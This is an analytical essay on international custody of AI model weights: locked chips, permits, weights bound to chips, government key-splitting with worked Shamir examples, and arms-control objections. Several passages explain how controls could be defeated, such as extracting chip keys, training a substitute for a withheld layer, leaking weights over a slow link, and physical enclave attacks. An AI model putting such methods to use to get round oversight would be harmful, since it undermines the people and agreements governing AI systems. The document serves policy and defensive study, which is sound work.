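Job 417 would then need a signed permit with the hash of version 1, the hash of the training data and an expiry time. The guarantee processor would check the permit before decrypting the weights, so the run could not start without one. Under a milder rule, the chips would accept any job but sign an entry with the hashes of the input and output weights, and the inspectorate would find out about an unapproved run afterwards. Under either rule, version 2 would leave the chips encrypted, so even an unapproved version would run only on approved devices.

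The permits bring back part of the problem the hardware was supposed to solve. Scher and Thiergart warn that approving individual jobs may be difficult without substantial access to the algorithms. An inspectorate could approve common jobs once and let the chips recognize them, but State A's newest methods, which it would most want to hide, would always need a new review.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chips could be designed to stop working unless they received a software update about every three months. If State A left the agreement, its chips would keep enforcing the old rules until the next update was due, and then stop. State A could keep using M for up to three months, but only for the uses already permitted. A shorter interval would reduce that period, but it would also make State A's data centers more dependent on whoever issued the updates. A government might see this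 as giving foreigners the power to shut down its infrastructure.

### What exists in late 2026

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that the full flexHEG design would take two to five years. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This version would be quicker because it adds a processor without changing the AI chip. The added processor can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to secure and mass-produce. They estimated that a version that only verified a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit.

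The world had an estimated few million high-performance AI chips at the time. Somebody would have to find them and get physical access to them, so even this approach would begin with people entering data centers. New chips with the controls built in would avoid these visits, but they would need more than a year of production to make up most of the world's supply.

The two-year estimate runs to November 2026, but it assumed strong political support, so that date does little to test it. Petrie and colleagues expected a more gradual start, in which companies' demand for model security and American export controls would lead to funding for the first components. The January 2025 export rules they cited would have required strict security at some foreign data centers from 2026, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind them.

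Demand from companies has produced some of the components. In March, the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced a service that uses Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors and releases the key to a model only after attestation. In August, before it released the Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, which combines existing standards into one signed record of which software ran and which policies applied to it. An inspectorate could use such records for the entries in M's log that State A's own software would otherwise write.

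Model size has been another obstacle. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the protected mode on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs. M is too large for eight H100s, even at one byte per weight. CoreWeave, another cloud company, plans to extend the protection across processors, GPUs and the fast links between them on Nvidia's Rubin servers, which it expects to offer in the last quarter of 2026.

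The companies selling these products make some claims that go too far. Corvex's co-founder called the protection "a certainty", but Corvex relies on Nvidia's protected mode, and Nvidia says its design does not protect against physical attack. A cloud provider's customer may reasonably accept that risk, because the provider would ruin its business if it were caught opening up the chips. That deterrent may not work on State A, which might consider M worth far more than any business. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues describe is meant for a host like State A, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

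### Weights that only certain chips can decrypt

Scher and Thiergart's idea of binding weights to chips needs less than a full flexHEG. Each approved chip has a private key and a matching public key. The owner encrypts M once, then encrypts the key that decrypts M separately with the public key of each of the 512 chips at Site 2. Only those chips can decrypt the weights, even if the encrypted file is copied elsewhere.

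This would fix two weaknesses in the sample log. Drive 88, which nobody wiped after it carried version 2 to Site 2, would be harmless without an approved chip. Deletion would also be more convincing. An inspector who watched State A destroy the private keys in all 512 chips would know that every encrypted copy had become unreadable, including any he didn't know about, as long as nobody had kept M's key elsewhere.

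The scheme still fails if the host extracts a single private key. State A could buy chips of the same type, practice on them, and attack an approved chip only once the method worked. With the key, it could decrypt M and make as many copies as it wanted while the 512 chips kept producing correct records.

Chips also break, and each replacement needs its own encrypted copy of M's key, so someone has to keep that key for as long as M is in use. If State A keeps it, the binding does little to restrict State A, so the inspectorate or a group of states would have to keep it. State A built M, so it could keep an unbound copy unless the binding took place during training.

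### One layer at a monitored center

Scher and Thiergart's more speculative idea is for a monitored center to compute one layer of M, a single stage in the sequence of calculations that every token passes through. They estimate that this approach could take one to five years. It requires no special security in the host's chips, but it would fail if the host got hold of the layer or trained a substitute.

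Training a substitute might be cheap. The host sends the center the numbers that go into the layer and gets back the numbers that come out, so ordinary use of M gives it exactly the examples that it needs to train an imitation. Suppose that M has 60 similar layers. About 0.8 billion of the 50 billion active parameters are then in the missing one, and training a replacement on a billion tokens would take

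6 × (8.3 × 10^8 active parameters) × (10^9 tokens) = 5 × 10^18 FLOP

or less than an hour and a half on one H100 at the speed assumed above. A good imitation might need a hundred times as many tokens, but that would still take less than a week on one chip. The center could make this harder by limiting the number of requests, though this would also limit the legitimate use of M.

The layer would also be easier to steal than the whole model. At one byte per weight it takes up about 17 gigabytes, which could leak through a link of one megabyte a second in under five hours, while all of M would take eleven and a half days. The center would also need a faster link than that. If M passes 10,000 two-byte numbers from layer to layer for each token, the center has to send back 20 kilobytes per token, so a megabyte a second would support only 50 tokens a second across all of M's users. The text of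 those 50 tokens would take up a few hundred bytes.

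## The case for dividing the keys among governments

Whoever holds the key to a model's weights decides who can use the model, however secure the chips are. If an inspectorate holds the key, one foreign office can switch the model off. Some writers propose that several governments own the weights jointly and divide the key, so that no state could use or alter the model alone.

The most concrete version is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would fund the project and own its models: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan,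 South Korea and Germany. They would encrypt the weights and each hold a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

### Why own the weights together

MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reasoning. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it ultimately follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then improved itself quickly, the board might gain enough of a lead to disarm every other power and become, in effect, a world government. A single government in that position could turn authoritarian with nobody able to oppose it, whereas several governments with real control could check one another.

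Forethought calls this scenario speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively. But if the scenario is at all likely, inspection is a poor remedy. Even if inspectors assured State B that State A had the model and was guarding it well, State A alone would still control the model.

Governments that don't expect superintelligence may still want a share. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. It argues that a group of "bridge powers" should build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went further and proposed that a single consortium be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

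MacAskill takes his model from Intelsat, the organization through which the United States and its allies built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the 1964 agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percent from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement on some of these decisions fell to 8.5 percent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

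Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, but it shows little about whether such a bargain would hold for weights, because a member that broke the rules could not leave with a copy of the satellites, and armed forces built separate systems for their own secrets. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could hold a member to its commitments once it had gained a decisive advantage, and their report does not propose splitting weights. MacAskill added that idea ten months later, to guard against the United States taking over the project's data centers once it had AGI.

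The voting rules in his proposal would not be enough for this. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent together. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though shares held by companies would carry no votes. Major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the total counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

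MacAskill's summary closes this gap by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits that condition and does not mention the divided weights. A divided key would give the other founders some control over the weights regardless of how votes were counted.

### Splitting a key among five states

A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests Shamir's secret sharing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but it takes three to determine a parabola.

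Suppose M's key is the number 42. (A real 32-byte key has up to 78 digits.) A machine picks two random numbers, 15 and 8, and forms the curve 42 + 15x + 8x². It then calculates one point on the curve for each of five states, keeping only the remainder after division by 97, a prime number larger than the key.

| State | x | 42 + 15x + 8x² | The state's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 65 | 65 |
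| B | 2 | 104 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 159 | 62 |
| D | 4 | 230 | 36 |
| E | 5 | 317 | 26 |

The machine hands out the pieces and wipes everything else. Any three states can now recover the key. For A, B and C the formula is three times A's piece, minus three times B's, plus C's:

3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236, which leaves 42 after division by 97

Every other trio has its own multipliers. C, D and E compute 10 × 62 − 15 × 36 + 6 × 26, which also comes to 236.

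Two states together learn nothing about the key. A and B can compute 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 = 174, which leaves a remainder of 77 when divided by 97, so they know that the key is 77 plus C's piece. But C's piece could be any number from 0 to 96, and each would give a different key, so all 97 keys remain equally likely no matter how much computing power A and B have.

The five states should split the key, not the weights, because in this scheme each piece is about as long as the secret being split. A piece of the key takes up 32 bytes, whereas a piece of the weights would take up a terabyte. All five can keep the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key. They have to trust the machine that makes the pieces, since it holds the whole key while it works.

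The threshold determines who can open the weights, who can block the others, and how many pieces the group can afford to lose.

| Split | Who can open M | Who can block | Pieces the group can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any three states | Any three | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one | 0 |
| 6 of 9 | Any six founders | Any four | 3 |
| 9 of 12, with four pieces for the US | The US and any five others | The US alone, or any four others | 3 |

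The six-of-nine rule is a problem for MacAskill's plan because six allies could decrypt the model without the United States. He gives the Americans a majority of the votes because he thinks they would accept nothing less, so they would hardly accept this. Shamir points out that a group can give its more important members extra pieces, as in the last row. There, the eight allies have only eight of the nine pieces needed, so they can't decrypt the model without the United States, which needs the help of five allies.

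### Once the pieces come together

Splitting the key among governments protects stored weights well. A thief who broke into the vaults of States B and C would have an encrypted file and two key shares that are useless without a third. A corrupt minister in State A would need accomplices in two other governments.

To run M, though, somebody has to bring three pieces together. In Shamir's own example, company executives each carry a card with one piece, and a check-signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs, and destroys its copy. Only the signature remains, whereas decrypting M leaves a terabyte of readable weights in the memory of the chips at Site 2 for as long as M is in service. Destroying the key afterwards does not secure those weights. The five states could send their pieces straight into an enclave, so that the key never existed anywhere else, but if the enclave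 failed, State A would have the weights and the other states could no longer use their pieces to restrain it.

This matters for the case that worries MacAskill most, in which the United States seizes the data centers on its soil. Those would hold half of the project's computing capacity, and the models in service there would already be decrypted. To stop them, he relies instead on kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. In a footnote, he concedes that the United States might not accept this and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. The allies could then deny the Americans some of the hardware, but the seized model would keep running on American-owned chips.

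### Who could veto a fine-tuning run

Suppose the five states have M in the vault under the three-of-five rule, and State A wants to run job 417, the fine-tuning on a billion tokens. State A has one piece of the key and needs two more, so it can go ahead unless at least three of the other four states refuse.

A piece opens the weights for any purpose, so it is less clear what the other states consent to. With two borrowed pieces, State A could train M on data quite different from what it had described. To tie their consent to the job, the other states would have to release their pieces only to an enclave running the approved training program on data with the approved hash. Version 2 would also have to leave the chips encrypted under a new key, which the five states would split again. Otherwise State A would be the sole owner of a model nearly identical to the one they owned together. If M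 were already in service at Site 2, its weights would be in memory, so State A could start training without anyone's piece, and only the enclave's software could prevent it.

MacAskill's list of major decisions covers deployment, the release of weights and limits on the principles the AI must follow, but not fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run that did not change those principles would therefore need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. But if the weights were encrypted at the time, the run would also need five other founders to supply their pieces of the key, and MacAskill does not say which rule would prevail.

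Developers fine-tune models constantly, and six governments could not consider every run. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries a say over relatively few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The governments would probably give standing permission for routine work. That would be practical, but the member whose power the split was supposed to limit would then control the cheapest way of altering a model.

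### Crises and withdrawals

If hackers attack State A's power grid while M is in the vault, State A might want M's help to find the grid's weaknesses before the hackers do. Two other governments would have to answer within hours. Their officials might be asleep, or they might demand something in return. Shamir warned in 1979 that giving each member a veto can paralyze a group.

Intelsat lowered its requirement after 60 days to resolve slow deadlocks. A split key cannot easily do the same, because the number of pieces needed to use it does not change with time. If the five states made an emergency set of pieces that any two could use, then any two could open M at any time, even without an emergency.

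Aarne and Petrie (2025) handle a similar problem more flexibly in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their version of the flexHEG chips, several states sign the rules, which expire unless renewed. Every state must sign new rules, but a smaller number can extend the current ones, so no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The equivalent for M would require three states to load a new version but only one or two to keep an approved version running. State A would then already have M in service when the attack came. The drawback is that some machine would always hold readable weights in its memory.

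Each member could also hold a complete copy of the weights. In the allied project that Belfield describes, members could transfer the trained weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model for local use while monitors watched for copying and dangerous fine-tuning. Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing a model with other states' locked chips so that each state could use it in private and nobody could withdraw it later. Either arrangement would solve State A's problem during the attack, but five hosts might then try to extract the weights, and only one would need to succeed.

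Withdrawal is easier to handle, at least when the departing member is not the host. If State E leaves, nobody can confirm that it has destroyed its piece, but the other four can draw a new curve through the same key and issue themselves new pieces, which do not combine with State E's old one. State E could then open M only if two of the others had also kept their old pieces.

If the host withdraws, it may keep the running model. But the remaining states would still have the encrypted file and at least three pieces, so they could rebuild the key and run M on their own chips if they had enough chips. With inspection alone, they would have no model after State A expelled the inspectors. Giving the United States extra pieces would remove this protection, since the eight allies could not decrypt the file if the United States withdrew.

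### Whether joint ownership needs more trust than inspection

Rivals can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for years while each kept its own missiles. Joint ownership requires more, because the owners have to agree on what to build, who may use it and when, and they depend on each other's consent in an emergency. MacAskill's membership list reflects this. All eight founders besides the United States are its allies. He leaves China out as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse, though China could join later on lesser terms.

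Aarne and Petrie give a more precise form of the objection, for rules on chips. They compare an agreement in which states only verify each other's conduct with one in which jointly signed rules bind everyone's chips, and they ask when a state would gain by breaking out. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. A state that values winning at 1.5, and expects a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in an open race, gains only if its chance p of winning satisfies

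1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × p > 1, or p > 0.74

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, not much better than a coin toss.

The agreement that gives a cheat the smaller head start is therefore more stable, and Aarne and Petrie think this is probably verification. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restraint the same day, whereas under joint rules the honest side's chips would still be locked while the cheat's ran freely. Aarne and Petrie also worry that a state might break the locks on its own chips and then withhold its signature to keep everyone else's locked. Divided keys carry the same danger whenever the host has a veto. The United States could capture M from the machines in its own data centers and then refuse to supply its pieces of the key, leaving the allies with a file they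 could not read.

Supporters of joint control reply that it makes sudden exits harder. Aarne and Petrie note that no state can rewrite jointly signed rules alone, so a state that wanted to leave would have to return to making unrestricted chips, giving the others time to react. Shamir recommended threshold schemes for mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests. A member of a three-of-five group does not have to trust any particular state, only that no three will conspire. MacAskill argues that his plan requires little trust because it shares few decisions, and that the realistic alternative for America's allies is a project in which they have no say.

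Shamir's point is right for stored weights, but once a model is in service, the members must again trust the host or its hardware. MacAskill's answer should persuade the allies more than the United States, which would be giving up sole control of something it could probably build alone. Under his proposal, it would get cost-sharing, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips in return. He has become more hesitant about such a project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will produce only a modest speed-up.

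Joint ownership would still require inspectors to check both members and non-members. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval, and other countries that wanted its benefits would have to show that they had not done so.

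## The case against intrusive custody

Inspectors, locked chips and divided keys would all require State A to reveal something to outsiders about a system it may consider one of its most valuable military assets. Many arms control researchers doubt that states would agree to this, and some think states should not. The most careful version of the argument comes from research on older weapons.

### Enough openness, but not too much

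*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money, because inspectors checking compliance would learn other things as well. Someone who searches an air base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, explains too little, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

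The model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more from attacking or from an arms race than from keeping the deal. A deal that relies on inspection is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions, and for some weapons none does.

If we ignore the fact that states value future benefits less than present ones, cheating doesn't pay when

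[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given month, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch it in a month when it has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat loses if caught, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values S = 10, G = 100 and k = 0.5, inspectors need a 13 percent chance of catching the cheat each month to deter cheating if λ is 2 percent, and a 42 percent chance if λ is 5 percent.

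Building missiles takes years, but someone with access to a model's weights can copy them in an afternoon. If cheating is certain to succeed before inspectors can respond (λ = 1), the level of monitoring (τ) drops out of the formula. Coe and Vaynman assume periods short enough that cheating is unlikely to succeed within one. For weights, those periods would have to be hours, with inspectors watching almost continuously. Monitoring that close is the most likely to exceed the maximum a state would accept.

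Supporters of custody can take some hope from the same formula. State A already has M, so a hidden copy benefits it only by allowing uses the agreement forbids. If the agreement lets State A use M largely as it likes, G is small and lighter monitoring is enough. Strict rules on use make a hidden copy more valuable.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was backing plots against him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. The United States took his refusals as signs of guilt and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but resisted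 the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would see how little war material it had.

The researchers judged how severe the trade-off was in each case when they already knew how the negotiations had ended. But British and American officials described the problem in much the same terms at the time, so the trade-off is hard to dismiss as a later theory.

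Supporters of inspection can also cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces. Better inspection design can therefore reduce the trade-off.

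Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors used a sensor to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, by their neutron signatures. A model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether the model would escalate a conflict.

### Weights on two scales

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector would learn about other things while checking it.

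| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: the superpowers agreed limits and could verify them by satellite | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites after 1970: talks failed or produced almost nothing |

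The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. One obstacle was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

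Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. States let inspectors in because inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military danger and recognized that inspections would reassure Moscow.

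Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and weights do badly on each of their tests. Civilian and military versions of M are both lists of numbers that may come from the same training run and operate in the same building. Converting one into the other takes a new instruction, or at most a short fine-tuning run like job 417. M could draft insurance letters and help plan air strikes on the same day. Another copy costs no more than the drive that stores it.

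However, a custody regime can avoid part of this problem because its inspectors need to check only whether every declared copy is at its logged location, not whether M is military. Counting encrypted drives in a vault reveals almost nothing about State A's armed forces, so weights at rest are closer to the nuclear case. The problem returns once M is in service at Site 2, where the same chips may serve hospitals and the air force. It also returns when inspectors look for undeclared copies, which could be in any office or barracks in the country.

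The forecast about AI is also weaker than the historical findings. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, because states often had little to gain from limiting them. They describe AI as one of these enabling technologies, so their own rule might have excluded it from the data set. Only five of their technologies are in the dead zone, and states did agree on a treaty for one of them, biotechnology, though without adequate verification.

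Some critics of intrusive custody suggest that states regulate behavior instead of capabilities. For a given model, this might mean a promise not to use it against power grids, with no inspection of the weights. Other states could then respond only after an attack, which is too late for anyone who thinks a single misuse could be catastrophic.

*Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No Will, No Control"), an article in the German international politics journal IPG-Journal, replies that the lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than verification. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors examined only agreed parts of each arsenal, and states could likewise submit only their riskiest models for testing. Inspectors would then have far fewer models to examine, but the riskiest are likely to be the ones State A's armed forces most want to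 keep private.

### Three inspections or seven

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and strategy, begins with the failed negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

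Neither figure, three inspections a year or seven, came from seismology. If one of twenty unexplained tremors in a year were a secret nuclear test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15 percent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 35 percent chance with seven. Scientists can calculate those percentages, but a government has to decide which is enough, and its domestic opponents can always say that it settled for too little. An inspectorate for model weights would face the same dispute over how many unexplained gaps in a log it could tolerate.

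The article applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. It proposes *filterable* monitoring, in which the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else an inspector might learn, and the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The inspectors' promise to ignore what they should not have seen would not be enough. The article says that whether anyone could achieve this for AI computing against a determined state is conjecture.

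The log for M shows why it would be difficult to record access without revealing sensitive information. The deployment entry leaves out prompts and outputs but gives the number of chips, 512. M needs about 10^11 operations per token, and 512 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^17 a second at their rated speed, so State B knows that State A can get at most 5 million tokens a second from M at that site. If the number of chips quadrupled one night, State B would know that something had happened. A year of entries would also show how often State A's developers fine-tune M and how long they take to put a new version into service.

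According to the article, analysts can combine such records with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and publications. Better AI would help them detect a violation, but it would also help them infer more from records that looked harmless when State A agreed to release them. State B could store the log and analyze it again with a much better model five years later. State A would therefore want to report less, which would make State B less certain that State A was complying and lead State B's domestic critics to demand more inspections. On this view, progress on one problem can make another worse.

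The article's argument is about training runs, and custody could reveal less in one respect. An inspectorate that only needs to know whether a model is still in its vault could ask for a monthly seal check, which would tell analysts very little. Logging every deployment creates much of the exposure. Techniques for proving a statement about a log without showing the log might reduce that exposure.

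Supporters also argue that secrecy has its own risks. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that good verification keeps governments from planning for the worst case. If State B knows nothing about M, it may assume that State A is about to attack with M and rush to build something similar. A state that reveals how many chips it has gives up a secret but may avoid a more expensive race. This works only if both sides want reassurance. *War on the Rocks* concedes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to join.

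Even if logs caught every violation, governments would still have to act on them. Coe and Vaynman assume that a detected violation ends the deal, and their model depends heavily on that assumption. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, writes in an occasional paper (NIPP 2026) that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, the United States would keep observing the limits on its own models long after a rival had stopped. Russia's breach of the INF Treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. A state cheating with copied weights would need far less than five years to benefit.

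### A few stores of weights

Critics can also object that custody would concentrate the most capable models in a few buildings, under a few officials, and so make them easier to abuse or steal.

Whoever approves requests to load a model's weights could refuse a hospital's request and approve one from the secret police. Compliance would also favor the largest companies, which can afford vaults, vetted custodians and inspectors on site. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that governments avoid any regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. The paper, written largely by staff of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, discusses AI regulation in general, but custody would be an obvious candidate for such a system. However, it also recommends that governments speed up work on verification so that parties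 who distrust each other can make agreements.

Supporters reply that a handful of companies and governments already control the best models, and nobody outside checks how they do it. Custody would add a record of access and, if the keys were divided, let others veto it. That is a good answer to the fear of a single ruler, but it doesn't help a small laboratory that can't afford to comply, unless the agreement covers only a few very large models.

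The risk of theft depends partly on how many sites hold M, because a thief needs to copy the weights from only one of them. If 30 ordinary data centers each have a 2 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 45 percent. With two vaults, it would be about 10 percent, even if their fame attracted better thieves and raised the risk at each to 5 percent. These figures are invented and assume independent break-ins, but they show that having few sites is an advantage as long as each one is well guarded.

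The objection is stronger if an international body pools many states' models in one depot, where one corrupt custodian could steal them all. Keeping each model in its own country avoids that risk, but the inspectorate's log would still help a thief because it shows where the weights are and when they move. A state would therefore want to report movements only after they were over. In a war, an enemy could also use the log to choose targets.

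In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. This is his judgment, and he gives no evidence for it. If he is right, locking up weights that China already has would achieve little, but the case for better security around the next model would be stronger.

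### Talks without commitments

A more practical objection is that the two governments whose consent matters most are far from ready for custody. After the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue should stay a modest exchange between technical experts. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons design, and what it does to reduce the risk. Neither would restrain its own development in exchange for restraint by the other. They reject a binding treaty or even shared norms as the goal, though they allow that the two sides might discuss red lines after years of building trust.

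MacCarthy and Schonander have reasons for keeping expectations low. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander want Chinese access to such models kept off the agenda. If the US government won't let Chinese institutions send questions to a model, it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into the building that holds the model's weights.

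Custody also conflicts with both countries' policies on published models. Nearly all of China's models are open, so anyone can download the weights, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to change this as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States has also encouraged open models, citing their "geostrategic value". Nobody can keep weights in custody after publishing them, so an agreement would have to either stop both countries from publishing their most capable models or exclude those models. Supporters can answer that a high threshold would spare most open models, but the threshold would have to rise as open models improved.

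*AI needs trust*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view from MacCarthy and Schonander on commitments, arguing that AI arms control will fail without the means to check them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since experts could work together on verification before their governments commit to anything. Panda recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. A treaty limiting the size of such tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990. The Cold War was ending by then, so the experiments alone don't explain why the treaty came into force.

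An equivalent for weights could start with a model that neither side cares about, so neither country would have to show the other anything it valued. American and Chinese engineers could lock the model in a vault, log its use for a month, and then try to smuggle out a copy. This would fit within the exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander want, which already includes ways of keeping models inside safe environments.

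## Can an enclave be trusted when the inspected state runs it?

If the vault in that experiment were an enclave of the kind sold today, engineers with the machine in their own building could probably extract the copy. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed that they had taken signing keys from current server enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. The makers replied that they do not design these products to withstand people with physical access to the machine.

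### What the makers promise

Companies that rent cloud computers use enclaves to protect themselves from hackers who have taken over the provider's software and from dishonest employees with an administrator's password. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a review of the field, describes the standard attacker as someone who controls all the software on the machine, including its firmware. That definition excludes attacks on the hardware.

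*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the enclave in AMD's server processors, lists the parties that a user still has to trust: AMD, whoever wrote the program inside the enclave, and whoever physically hosts the running machine. The host is usually also the company that operates the cloud software, so a customer who uses the enclave because they distrust the company's administrators must still trust the staff who guard its machines.

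State A employs the security staff, so it can take a server out of service for a month and send it to a national laboratory without hiding this from them. It may also own the factory that made the chips. An enclave at Site 2 still helps inspectors against a rogue administrator or a foreign spy, but much less against State A itself.

The gap in physical security comes from a commercial choice. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chipmakers have moved toward enclaves that add very little overhead but are less resistant to physical attack, so cloud companies have to guard the machines. This is a good trade for a bank or a hospital. A government that wanted stronger physical resistance, even with more overhead, would have to pay someone to build it.

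*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) separates "basic" physical attacks, which the GPUs' protected mode should withstand, from "sophisticated" ones, which are out of scope. It gives no measure of money or skill for telling the two apart. The protected mode also relies on an enclave in the server's Intel or AMD processor, so a weakness there also weakens Nvidia's protection. In the eight-GPU mode for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

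### What researchers have found

| Finding | Enclaves concerned | What the host needs | What the host could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Physical access, under $1,000 | A key that signs false attestations |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current servers, and through them Nvidia's GPU attestation | Physical access, under $1,000 | Secret keys, including attestation keys |
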